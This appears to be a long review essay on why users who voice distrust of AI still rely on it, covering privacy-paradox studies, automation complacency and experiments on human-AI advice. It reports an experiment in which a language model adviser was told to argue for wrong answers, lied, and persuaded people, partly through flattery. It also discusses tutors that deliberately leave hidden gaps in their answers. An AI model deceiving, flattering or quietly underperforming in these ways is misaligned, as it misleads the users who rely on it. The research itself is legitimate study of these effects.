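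In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026; first version 2017) studied MIT students who had signed up for free Bitcoin. They asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered a randomly chosen group a free pizza in return. The pizza sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy, for instance by making up addresses. The students also chose a digital wallet from a randomly ordered list, and the order affected their choice, often against their stated views on privacy. Giving them more information about the trade-offs didn't bring their choices closer to those views.

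Some lawyers and economists conclude that people don't care much about privacy. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, cites several, including the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar, who wrote that most people "don't mind paying with their data". On this view, regulators should go by behaviour and worry less about surveys. The equivalent view of AI is that someone who lets a chatbot sort out their pension can't distrust it very much, so the assistant can ignore any distrust they express.

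### Small changes that move the price

Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who has run many of these experiments, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He and his colleagues argue that behaviour is a poor measure of how much people value privacy, because it changes with details that shouldn't matter.

In one experiment, Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers at a mall either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to the shopper's name, then let them swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, while only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one. Both groups faced the same choice between $2 and anonymity, but an observer would estimate the share of shoppers who value anonymity at $2 or more as half from the first group's choices and a tenth from the second's.

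A survey by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein, which Solove also discusses, found an even larger gap. People would pay about $5 a month to obtain privacy but wanted about $80 a month to give it up. Neither figure is obviously the true value they place on privacy.

Reliance on AI probably depends on similar details, such as whether the assistant first shows users a completed form or two columns of fees and an empty box. Its designers should therefore make choosing alone about as easy as accepting a recommendation.

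Another of these studies suggests a problem with adding checks for distrustful users. Laura Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that people who feel in control of what they disclose tend to disclose more, apparently because they underestimate what others can do with the information. An "approve" button gives the pension user control over whether the form goes off tonight, but it doesn't make the exit charge on the form more accurate. If the finding carries over to AI, the button could make the user more willing to delegate without making delegation safer. The assistant should put the doubtful charge next to the button, so that the user has a specific figure to approve or reject.

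This explanation isn't a reason to put the user's words above their behaviour, though. Acquisti and his colleagues also think people are often unsure of their own privacy preferences, and that their answers depend on how a researcher asks. Someone who has just read about a chatbot's mistakes may open a conversation with "I don't trust AI", but might not have mentioned it on another day.

### Using something because there seems to be no way out

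Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who study communication, think that many people want to control what companies know about them but have given up because they feel unable to. In a 2019 article they call this "digital resignation". In a survey they published with Michael Hennessy in 2015, 58% of Americans both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this resignation, for instance with privacy policies that hardly anyone can follow.

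Solove considers resignation a rational response. To manage their privacy properly, people would have to find out how thousands of organisations might combine and analyse their data over many years. Someone who clicks "accept" without reading may therefore care a good deal about privacy but have concluded that reading wouldn't help.

Resignation explains some reliance on AI well. An employee may have to use an assistant because the company has built it into every program, and a customer may use a chatbot because the bank has closed its telephone line. When these people say "I don't trust AI", they may be protesting about having no choice. Accuracy figures wouldn't address that complaint, so the assistant would do better to mention any alternative, such as a paper form or a phone number that a person answers. The assistant's maker also shouldn't count continued use as approval.

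The explanation fits less well when people seek AI out. Nobody made the pension user open a chatbot, and they could still read the two documents themselves. A person can stop using chatbots far more easily than withdraw from every database that holds their name. The deadline may have left the pension user with poor alternatives, but the assistant can ask about those and sometimes improve them, for example by drafting a request for more time.

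### General attitudes and particular choices

Solove denies that the paradox exists. He argues that when people say they value privacy, they are expressing a general attitude that covers many kinds of information and many possible recipients. When they hand over a date of birth, they are judging one risk in one setting. The attitude and the decision can differ without being inconsistent, and researchers can't infer the attitude from the decision.

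He applies this to an experiment in Germany, where Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch let people buy a DVD from either of two online shops. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's monthly income and full date of birth. The other asked for the year of birth and favourite colour. Although 95% of the participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information, nearly all of them chose the cheaper shop. Solove replies that they gave the data to a shop that had to obey European privacy law, and probably expected little harm. The choice doesn't show that they value privacy at less than a euro, because someone who gives a retailer their address for a dollar wouldn't sell it to a stalker at that price.

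Another of his examples is Zeynep Tufekci's study of social media profiles. Students freely listed their religion and sexual orientation, which seems careless if privacy means keeping sensitive facts secret. But the odds that a man listed his phone number were three times those for a woman. Women have more reason to expect unwanted calls, so the students seem to have been thinking about what could go wrong rather than how sensitive each fact was.

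Applied to AI, the argument is that a user's remark about distrusting AI might cover chatbots, deepfakes and military drones, while their request concerns one form on one night. This difference would explain why surveys find less trust in "AI tools" than in the answers people get from them. The assistant can find out whether the user's distrust extends to this task.

Solove's argument seems right about most of the experiments, but it has two weaknesses. First, Norberg and her colleagues asked people to predict whether they would disclose particular details, then compared those predictions with what they later disclosed, so a difference in generality explains little of the result. Second, if an attitude is general enough, no single choice could count against it, yet a person who said they valued privacy and disclosed everything to everyone, every day, would surely be inconsistent at some point.

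The pension user's remark is also more specific than a survey answer, because the user made it to the assistant just before asking for help. The assistant can reasonably conclude that the remark and the request may be compatible, but not that the remark is irrelevant.

Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, reaches a similar view from an online field experiment. He attributes the apparently inconsistent behaviour to structural uncertainty about risk, meaning that people disclose information in conditions where they can't work out how likely harm is. If people who use AI face the same problem, the assistant should tell the pension user which lines might be wrong and how much harm each error would do. This may have only a limited effect, since the students in Athey and colleagues' study had information about the trade-offs and still chose against their stated preferences.

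### How far concern predicts behaviour

People who worry about privacy behave somewhat differently from those who don't. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, pooled 166 studies from 34 countries with 75,269 participants. Concerned people were as likely as others to use social networks, as the paradox predicts. But they were less likely to use online services in general, shared less information, and took more steps to protect themselves. These tendencies were small, so knowing how concerned someone is doesn't tell us much about what they will do on a given day.

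A second meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis to explore privacy cognition and information disclosure of internet users*, covers 104 studies and 42,256 people. It separates people's general concern about privacy from the risk they see in disclosing something. Perceived risk reduced both how much people intended to disclose and how much they did disclose, whereas concern reduced only how much they intended to. The finding about concern is doubtful, because critics who reran the analysis found that the comparison behind it included a mathematically impossible figure. The finding about risk fits Solove's argument, since a judgement about a particular risk ought to predict a particular choice better than a general worry does.

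The results for social networks suggest that concern may affect how people use a service even when it doesn't stop them from using it. A worried person joins the network, like all their friends, but posts less. Similarly, the pension user may be willing to use the assistant but want the work done more carefully. If so, the assistant should treat the remark as guidance on how to do the task, which is close to what OpenAI's Model Spec recommends.

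### Where the comparison with privacy breaks down

Privacy harms usually come later and out of sight. A shopper who told Luci about their vanity would never learn whether a marketer had bought the answer, and could hardly trace a later harm back to it. People therefore get little chance to learn from disclosing too much. An AI assistant's mistakes are sometimes much easier to see. If the assistant copies a fee wrongly, the pension user can find the right one in the terms they pasted. Checking lets them act on their distrust while still relying on the assistant.

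The rest of the pension decision is much more like disclosing data, since the user can't look up whether the chosen scheme will suit them in twenty years. The assistant could help by separating what the user can verify tonight from what they would have to take on trust.

Privacy also differs from accuracy in that the risk doesn't threaten the benefit. The German shoppers got their DVD whatever the shop did with their data, so they could distrust the shop and still be sure of the benefit. The pension user who doubts the assistant's accuracy is doubting the benefit itself, because a wrong comparison may be worse than no comparison. This makes stated distrust and reliance harder to reconcile than in the privacy experiments. Pointing out that the attitude is general and the choice particular doesn't fully explain the gap, because the user must also have a reason to want an answer they think may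 be wrong.

Some distrust of AI is concern about privacy, and Ipsos suspected this was true of people who use AI tools without trusting them. The privacy research applies directly to users with this concern. The assistant doesn't need a name, policy number or date of birth to compare two schemes, and could say so before the user pastes them in. The form needs these details, but the user can fill them in by hand.

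### Distrusted, but better than the alternatives

Someone can distrust an option and still choose it, because choosing means comparing it with the alternatives. A hiker who distrusts an old bridge may still cross it if the river looks worse. A user who says "I don't trust AI" and then asks it to "choose a scheme for me" is contradicting themselves only if they also think a better way of choosing is available.

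In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with pumps that could be controlled automatically or by hand, and introduced faults along the way. Operators generally used the automatic controls when their trust in them exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and took over when the reverse was true. So an operator who had little trust in the automatic controls might still use them often, if they had even less confidence in themselves.

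This suggests that an assistant can help a distrustful user by becoming more reliable or by making the user better at the decision. A plain explanation of what a guaranteed income is might make the pension user confident enough to choose alone. They would then rely on the assistant less, even though their trust in it hadn't changed.

The point also holds when people simply add up what each option is worth. Suppose picking the better of two schemes is worth £1,000 more to a user than picking the worse one. The user expects to be right 50% of the time alone, and expects the AI to be right 60% of the time. A human adviser would be right 85% of the time but charges £300. The expected value of each option is the chance of being right multiplied by £1,000, minus any fee.

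| Option | Chance of being right | Fee | Expected value with £1,000 at stake | Expected value with £20,000 at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide alone | 50% | none | £500 | £10,000 |
| Follow the AI | 60% | none | £600 | £12,000 |
| Pay the adviser | 85% | £300 | £550 | £16,700 |

With £1,000 at stake, following the AI is the best option. Someone who expects it to be wrong four times in ten has good reason both to say they don't trust it and to use it. They can trust the adviser far more and still be right not to hire him or her, because the extra accuracy is worth £250 and costs £300.

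The last column shows how limited this defence is. The adviser's advantage grows with the amount at stake but the fee doesn't, so above £1,200 the adviser is the better choice. Most pension transfers involve much more than that. By this arithmetic, delegating a large decision to an AI you distrust makes sense only if you can't get better help, can't afford it, or would have to wait too long for it. With £20,000 at stake and a deadline tonight, the assistant might help most by finding out whether the deadline can move.

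The calculation also depends on the user's expectations being roughly right. If the AI actually picks the better scheme 45% of the time, the user would do better to toss a coin. Their reliance would still be rational given what they believed, but it wouldn't be appropriate. An assistant that knows its record on such comparisons should share that record with the user, who can then redo the calculation.

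### Students at two in the morning

Some recent studies suggest that people do compare AI with the alternatives in this way, though accuracy is only part of the comparison. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for an hour or more each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering problems by people and by AI, including some that were deliberately wrong, and talked about where they usually go for help. They trusted teaching assistants, who know the subject and where students get stuck, but often avoided asking them because they feared looking stupid or being a nuisance. They doubted AI's accuracy but used it heavily. One student called AI terrible at maths but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another knew that AI makes mistakes but liked being able to ask in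 private, and admitted to using it more than they probably should.

The interviews covered only eight students from one field, so they can't show how common this is, and the researchers relied on the students' own accounts of how much they use AI. But the interviews do show, as a general survey question would not, that these students weren't confused about their own views. They wanted accuracy, privacy and an answer before morning, and the source they trusted most offered only accuracy.

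Pal and colleagues want AI tutors to lead students back to human help, for instance by drafting a question to take to a teaching assistant. That would also suit the pension user, who might be embarrassed to ask an adviser what an exit charge is. But Pal and colleagues also propose that a tutor leave intentional gaps in its answers, or become less accessible when someone seems to be using it to avoid people. A student who knows about the gaps may learn from filling them. An assistant that hid a gap from someone trying to finish a pension form would be doing worse work without saying so, which is what a distrustful user has most reason to resent.

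Trust in other people matters as well. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian undergraduates to choose a guide for each of 30 situations, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. The options were AI, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Students chose adults most often (35% of the time), followed by AI (28%). Yet they had rated their trust in AI lower than their trust in peers, at an average of 3.2 compared with 3.6. They chose AI most often for factual questions, which a trustworthy friend may not be able to answer. Students with less trust in people also chose AI more often. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was small, but the results fit the idea that reliance on AI depends on the alternatives. A user who distrusts AI may distrust financial advisers more, and sending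 that user to an adviser wouldn't help much.

### Asking about the task at hand

A larger experiment suggests that the gap narrows when researchers ask about the task itself. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers simulated the AI with scripted answers so they could fix its accuracy on each task. Over 30 rounds, participants estimated how accurate it was and decided whether to accept its output or act on their own. Those who believed it was more accurate delegated more, so what people said about the AI mostly matched what they did with it, presumably because both concerned the same system doing the same job.

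Self-confidence mattered less than Lee and Moray's work would suggest. Biswas and colleagues report in their summary that more confident people relied on the AI less than others with the same beliefs about its accuracy, but in their introduction they report no effect of confidence after accounting for those beliefs. Either way, people's beliefs about the AI were the main influence. The pension user's estimate of how well the assistant compares fees would therefore be more useful than their opinion of AI, and the assistant could get it by asking, "Is there a part of this you think I'll get wrong?"

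Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found a weaker connection when they asked about delegation in general. They gave 20 professionals an AI agent and half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. People's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work. Their actual delegation was much more informative, since those who handed over more completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. The study is small and its task far more open-ended than accepting or rejecting an answer, so the contrast with the simulation may not be due to the questions alone. Still, an assistant has reason not to rely on a one-time setting for how much users like to delegate.

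Even a specific belief about an AI may come from experience with a different task. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people who finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the task and the AI's accuracy had both changed. The pension user may expect bad fee comparisons partly because a chatbot once misread their holiday photos. If they mention this, the assistant can point out that reading pasted text is a different task, and give its record on that task if it has one.

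The assistant shouldn't expect users to change their minds quickly. Biswas and colleagues found that people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a user expects the AI to be right half the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get five out of ten answers right. It then gets eight of the next ten right. By Bayes' rule the user should now expect it to be right 65% of the time (13 out of 20), but a user who revises only half as far would expect about 58%. Users can therefore keep voicing distrust for some time after the assistant has started to earn their trust, or keep trusting it for just as long after it has got worse.

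## Does distrust make people check? Automation complacency and AI advice

People who distrust an AI but have nothing better can still use it safely if they check its work. The pension user might compare every figure on the form with the schemes' terms and refuse to sign until they match. The assistant could then do as they asked, because their checking would protect them from its mistakes. But if people who voice distrust check no more than anyone else, their request is weaker evidence of consent than it seems. The user may have let the assistant choose only because they expected to catch its errors, and if they then sign without looking, they take a risk they didn't mean to accept.

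### Why people stop checking

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which participants were supposed to notice and fix. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them.

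So participants could do the checking, but their other tasks took their attention. In a review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey likewise found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Similarly, they found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid's bad advice or to miss problems it fails to point out.

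If complacency comes from divided attention, people who distrust a machine can still fail to check it. They would be fairly safe if complacency came only from believing too firmly in the machine. The pension user has to find a policy number, work out what a guaranteed income is and submit the form by midnight. With so little time, their distrust helps only if it makes them set some aside for checking.

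Bad experiences may protect people better than general suspicion. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey found that people who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked it more thoroughly, although some still followed it when it was wrong. So a user who once caught a chatbot inventing a fee may check fees more carefully than one who has only read that chatbots make things up.

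People can leave an answer unchecked without being complacent. Neville Moray, who studied how operators monitor machines, pointed out that someone who checks as often as they should will still miss some faults. We need to know how much checking would have been worthwhile before we call someone complacent. Suppose a wrong exit charge would cost the pension user £2,000. Checking the charge takes ten minutes, which they value at £20, and catches four errors in five. If the assistant gets such charges wrong 5% of the time, the check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £80 on average, so skipping it is a mistake. At an error rate of 1%, the check saves an average of £16, which is less than the £20 their time is worth, so skipping it is reasonable.

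### An adviser that was always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people stop following an adviser with a bad record. The researchers registered their predictions and methods in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. For one question, they had to decide whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. They got about half of the questions right.

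Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, a language model, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. Jones and colleagues had told the adviser which answer to argue for, right or wrong, and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the last question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

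In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the right answer after each conversation, so one group saw its adviser fail four times in a row. In the second, 128 students had the same kind of conversations but never learned the right answers. At the end of both experiments, students rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Adopted its last answer (with feedback) | Reliability rating (with feedback) | Adopted its last answer (no feedback) | Reliability rating (no feedback) |
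| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 | 88% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 | 89% | 3.9 |

With feedback, students gave the always-wrong adviser a poor rating of 2.5, yet 61% of them adopted its last answer. Some would have changed their answer without the advice, because they felt very unsure about the last question. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the student's confidence from 0 to 1, so a student with no confidence would switch half the time and a student who was certain would never switch. Confidence averaged 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40% and leaves 21 percentage points attributable to the adviser.

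Distrust did make a difference. Students were much less likely to follow the always-wrong adviser than the always-right one, and they grew warier as it kept getting answers wrong. When its answer to the first question differed from theirs, they switched to its answer 56% of the time, but by the fourth question this had fallen to 35%. The figure rose again on the last question, probably because students were less sure of their own answers. Distrust therefore protected them best on questions they thought they could answer themselves, but people mostly ask an assistant questions they can't answer themselves.

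The students who followed the adviser very likely distrusted it, although the 2.5 and the 61% describe the whole group. Even if every student who resisted gave the lowest possible rating of 1, those who followed the adviser would have averaged about 3.5, below the scale's midpoint of 4. The timing of the ratings is a bigger problem, because students gave them after learning whether the last answer was right. Some who had just been misled again may have rated the adviser lower than they would have a minute earlier.

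Were the students wrong to follow it? Suppose a student thinks their own answer is 60% likely to be right, which is roughly what 21% confidence means on this scale, and after four failures expects the adviser to be right one time in six. If its arguments told them nothing, its disagreement should have made them more confident in their own answer:

(0.6 × 5/6) ÷ (0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/6) = 88%

But the students heard arguments too, and on the last question the adviser argued for the truth about half the time. Across all three groups, accuracy on that question barely changed, from 51% before the conversations to 47% after. Students who followed a discredited adviser weren't necessarily worse off, but they had little reason to expect that following it would be harmless.

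### When nobody learns the right answer

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference to whether people followed it: 89% of students followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four, and 90% followed one that had been right every time. Yet students estimated that the always-wrong adviser had been wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer to one question, but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

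The two experiments took place at different times, so the students may have differed in other ways. For the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by choosing as the last question the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the "correct" answer.

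| Adviser's record | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

The paper's abstract doesn't say which experiment the four conversation figures come from, so a reader could easily take them for averages over all four experiments. The figures are lower than the 95% and 61% in the first experiment mainly because these students started out sure of their answers. Chance switching was also much rarer, at just under 3%. The figure for the always-wrong adviser with feedback was therefore about 18 points above chance, close to the 21 points in the first experiment, but this time the excess was small enough to be luck. Without feedback, the figure was slightly higher for the always-wrong adviser than for the always-right one, but that difference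 could also be luck.

The pension user is probably most like the students in the second experiment, who were unsure of their answers and never found out who was right, so they could keep using a poor adviser for a long time. Checking a copied fee against the terms gives the user some feedback tonight, but very little about how well the assistant weighed the guarantee.

### Distrusting the adviser but believing the argument

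A person can think an adviser unreliable and still find its argument convincing, since an unreliable adviser can make a valid argument. The third experiment suggests that this happens. Among students who had seen the adviser fail four times, a conversation still persuaded more of them than a bare hint did (21% versus 6%). Among students given no feedback, the figures were 48% and 16%. The bad record made both conversations and hints less persuasive, and Jones and colleagues found no clear difference in the size of the two effects.

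Explanations may not protect distrustful users. An explanation gives the pension user something to check, but it can also persuade them when they can't judge whether it's right. For example, "Scheme B is better because its guarantee survives the transfer" sounds equally convincing whether or not the guarantee survives. It is safer for the assistant to name the clause that preserves the guarantee, because the user can then check the claim against a document the assistant didn't write.

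The odds that the model won a participant over were also about two and a half times as high when its first message flattered them, after adjusting for what the participant had said first. Jones and colleagues didn't vary flattery at random, so it may not be the cause. Still, an assistant that answers "I don't trust AI" by praising the user's scepticism might make them less sceptical.

Students who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start but were no better at resisting the adviser, which resembles Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about experts. Students who said they like thinking hard resisted slightly more. Both findings are further signs that protection comes from the effort people put into a particular answer.

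In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the right answer each time. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with GPT-5 correctly judged it to be an AI. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. Even on the first question, before the adviser had any record, participants who disagreed with it switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and then falls, though they had expected it to build up. By "trust" they mean following the advice, which is reliance. They didn't ask participants beforehand what they thought of AI, and going by the national surveys, quite a few would have said they distrust it.

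### How far these experiments apply

There is no record of any participant saying beforehand that they distrusted AI. Those who came to distrust the adviser did so during the experiment, because of its mistakes. That is arguably a better reason for distrust than most people have, and it might protect them more than a general attitude would. But someone who has distrusted AI for years may have habits, such as always looking up a second source, that a student can't develop in half an hour.

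The participants also couldn't use such habits, because Jones and colleagues told them not to consult outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. The experiments therefore measured whether people resist bad advice in conversation, and can't show whether they would have checked it elsewhere. The pension user has both sets of terms to hand, and so is better protected against bad advice than the students were.

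Ordinary assistants also aren't instructed to persuade people of falsehoods. GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, made false statements in nearly every conversation where it had to defend a wrong answer. An ordinary assistant's mistakes are accidental, and it may drop a claim when the user objects. But it is usually right, so its users have less reason to stay alert.

The participants had little reason to try hard, since nobody paid them for correct answers. In the first two experiments, the instructions mentioned only "an advisor", warned that it might not always be correct, and asked students to think critically. The results are more worrying because students followed bad advice despite that warning. The fourth experiment used a newer model and older participants, but everyone in it got feedback and no adviser was always wrong. The finding that people ignore an adviser's record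 when they get no feedback therefore comes from students at one American university.

For these reasons, the percentages are a poor estimate of how often people follow bad advice in daily life. The experiments are better evidence that people can recognise an adviser as unreliable and still adopt its answers.

### Whether attitudes predict what people do

*Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) compared the advice people said they preferred with how they used advice when forecasting world events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in a second study they liked a mixture of the two best. These preferences made no difference to how much the advice changed their forecasts, which depended on how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with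 them.

A follow-up, *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), let participants choose their adviser. They tended to pick the mixture of human and algorithmic advice, as their stated preferences would suggest, but they revised their forecasts in the same way whichever adviser they had picked. Attitudes seem to affect people's choice of adviser more than their use of the advice. This fits NORC's finding that people who distrust AI's information use AI less. It also suggests that those who use it anyway may treat its answers much as everyone else does.

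Participants in the same experiments asked for advice more selectively when they had to pay for it, and the advice they did ask for improved their accuracy more. An assistant that answers instantly and for free doesn't make a distrustful user stop and decide whether the advice is worth having.

People can also say they trust an AI and still make most decisions themselves. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous from a list of features. After five practice rounds with an AI model, participants could either classify each of 20 new mushrooms themselves or hand the decision to the model without seeing its answer. They delegated 35% of the decisions, although nearly nine in ten of them knew little or nothing about mushrooms. When they decided for themselves, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared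 with 20% for the model. Yet by the end, most said they were inclined to trust the model.

Their caution lowered their scores. A right answer earned 15 points, and in the high-risk group a wrong one lost 25. With these error rates, delegating gained an average of 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 25 = 7 points per mushroom, while deciding alone lost about 3. Raising the penalty from 10 points to 25 did not significantly change how often people delegated. This is some evidence against the idea that higher stakes will make people rely on AI more sensibly, but only about £2 of participants' pay was at risk.

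Abbaspour Onari and colleagues stress that people who delegated more also reported more trust afterwards. The link is statistically significant, but their figures imply that delegation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the trust ratings. They also asked about trust just before the 20 decisions, but they don't report whether those answers predicted who would delegate.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju did find such a link when they asked people about the task in front of them. So a general preference for human or machine advice predicts little about how people use it, while a belief about one system doing one job predicts a good deal more. But the two kinds of question come from different experiments, and giving an estimate just before a decision may itself push people to act in line with it. When the pension user says "I don't trust AI", the assistant should infer very little about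 how carefully they will read the form.

### Checking in real conversations

In ordinary use, people question some AI answers, but not most. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed real chatbot conversations that users had either shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. They used a language model to classify users' replies to about 369,000 answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support, as in "Are you sure?", or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases.

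A few conversations contained much of this questioning. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. This may be partly because people who run code find out at once if it fails, which would fit what Jones and colleagues found about feedback.

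The assistants gave users little to check. Almost a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some appeals may have been misclassified, and some sources may be missing from the records, but even on a cautious estimate, appeals to authority outnumbered web addresses by about ten to one. A distrustful user who wanted to verify an appeal to authority with no web address would have had to find the source themselves.

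Cautious wording also did little to make people check. Compared with carrying on, users were 10% more likely to ask for support after an answer that expressed uncertainty than after other answers, 23% more likely after one that suggested checking, and about 73% more likely after one that included web addresses. These are associations, and people who ask demanding questions may receive more links. But they give designers no reason to expect that adding "I could be wrong" to an answer will make a distrustful user check it.

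By the definition of complacency, whether 28.7% is too little depends on how often the answers were wrong and how much harm the mistakes would have done. Biswas and Lin measured neither. They also didn't measure trust, so nobody can tell from these records whether the sceptical tenth would say they distrust AI. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is also a weak check, because the reply comes from the system that may have made the mistake.

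The records also leave out checking done outside the chat. A user who looks up an answer in another tab appears in them as someone who carried on. Biswas and Lin could classify an answer only if the user replied to it, so they had to drop the last answer in any conversation that ended with one. Checking matters most for that answer, because it is often the one a person acts on. The pension user's last message from the assistant might be a finished form, and the chat would look the same whether they spent an hour comparing it with the terms or signed it within a minute. The assistant therefore can't take silence as a sign that the user has checked. A question about one figure, such as "Does the exit charge in box 9 match your scheme's terms?", is harder to answer without looking than "Have you checked everything?"

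## Does it help when the assistant adapts to distrust?

People who distrust an assistant often don't check its work, so the assistant might protect them better by changing how it gives advice. It could give more reasons when a user is about to dismiss a good answer, or slow the user down when they are about to accept a bad one. If these changes improve users' decisions, designers have a practical reason, apart from the philosophical arguments, to pay attention to what users say about trust.

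### A trust score after every decision

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested the idea most directly. Each participant made 30 decisions with an AI's advice. For each decision, they first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, gave a final answer, and learned the correct one. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task.

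Some participants, laypeople with a degree, chose between two answers to school science questions, while others, who were doctors, chose among four diagnoses for an invented patient. Srinivasan and Thomason recruited the doctors online and dropped any who scored close to chance, in case they had lied about their qualifications. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time. Some of the laypeople instead used an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time.

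The ratings were closely related to what people did next. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses they had at first disagreed with, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise. Laypeople showed the same pattern.

General preferences for human or machine advice made no such difference in the forecasting experiments, but these trust ratings were about a single system that people had just watched succeed or fail at one job. Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer. These were calculated from averages at each level of trust, so they overstate how predictable any one person is. The researchers also didn't control how much anyone trusted the AI, so a doctor's confidence in their own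 judgement may explain part of the link.

Asking users to rate their trust seems to have little effect on how much they rely on the AI. Laypeople who rated their trust switched to the AI's answer in 49% of disagreements, compared with 50% for those who weren't asked. An assistant could probably ask the pension user how much they trust it to compare fees without changing their reliance on it.

### Changing the advice to fit the score

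Srinivasan and Thomason then let the AI respond to the ratings. When a participant's trust was below 5, it added a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, a reason or two why its answer might be wrong. For a seven-year-old with a hoarse voice, for example, it suggested laryngitis but pointed out that pain around one tonsil could be a sign of tonsillitis.

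Both additions helped. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31%, depending on the task and the version of the AI, and improved final accuracy by 10–19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Showing the same explanations all the time helped less, and showing supporting explanations constantly made the doctors less accurate.

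The supporting explanations seem to have done more than push people towards the AI, which was usually right. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in a random 60% of disagreements will accept 60% of its wrong answers and reject 40% of its right ones, so the two error rates add up to 100%. At a random 80%, the rates are 80% and 20%, with the same total. A push in one direction therefore doesn't change the total. In the experiments the total fell by 9–38% at low trust and by 19–36% at high trust, so people must have become better at telling good advice from bad.

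Delays had mixed results. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before giving their final answer reduced over-reliance. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds didn't help them. The message was also false, since the AI did no extra reasoning. A distrustful user who found that out would have good reason to distrust the assistant more.

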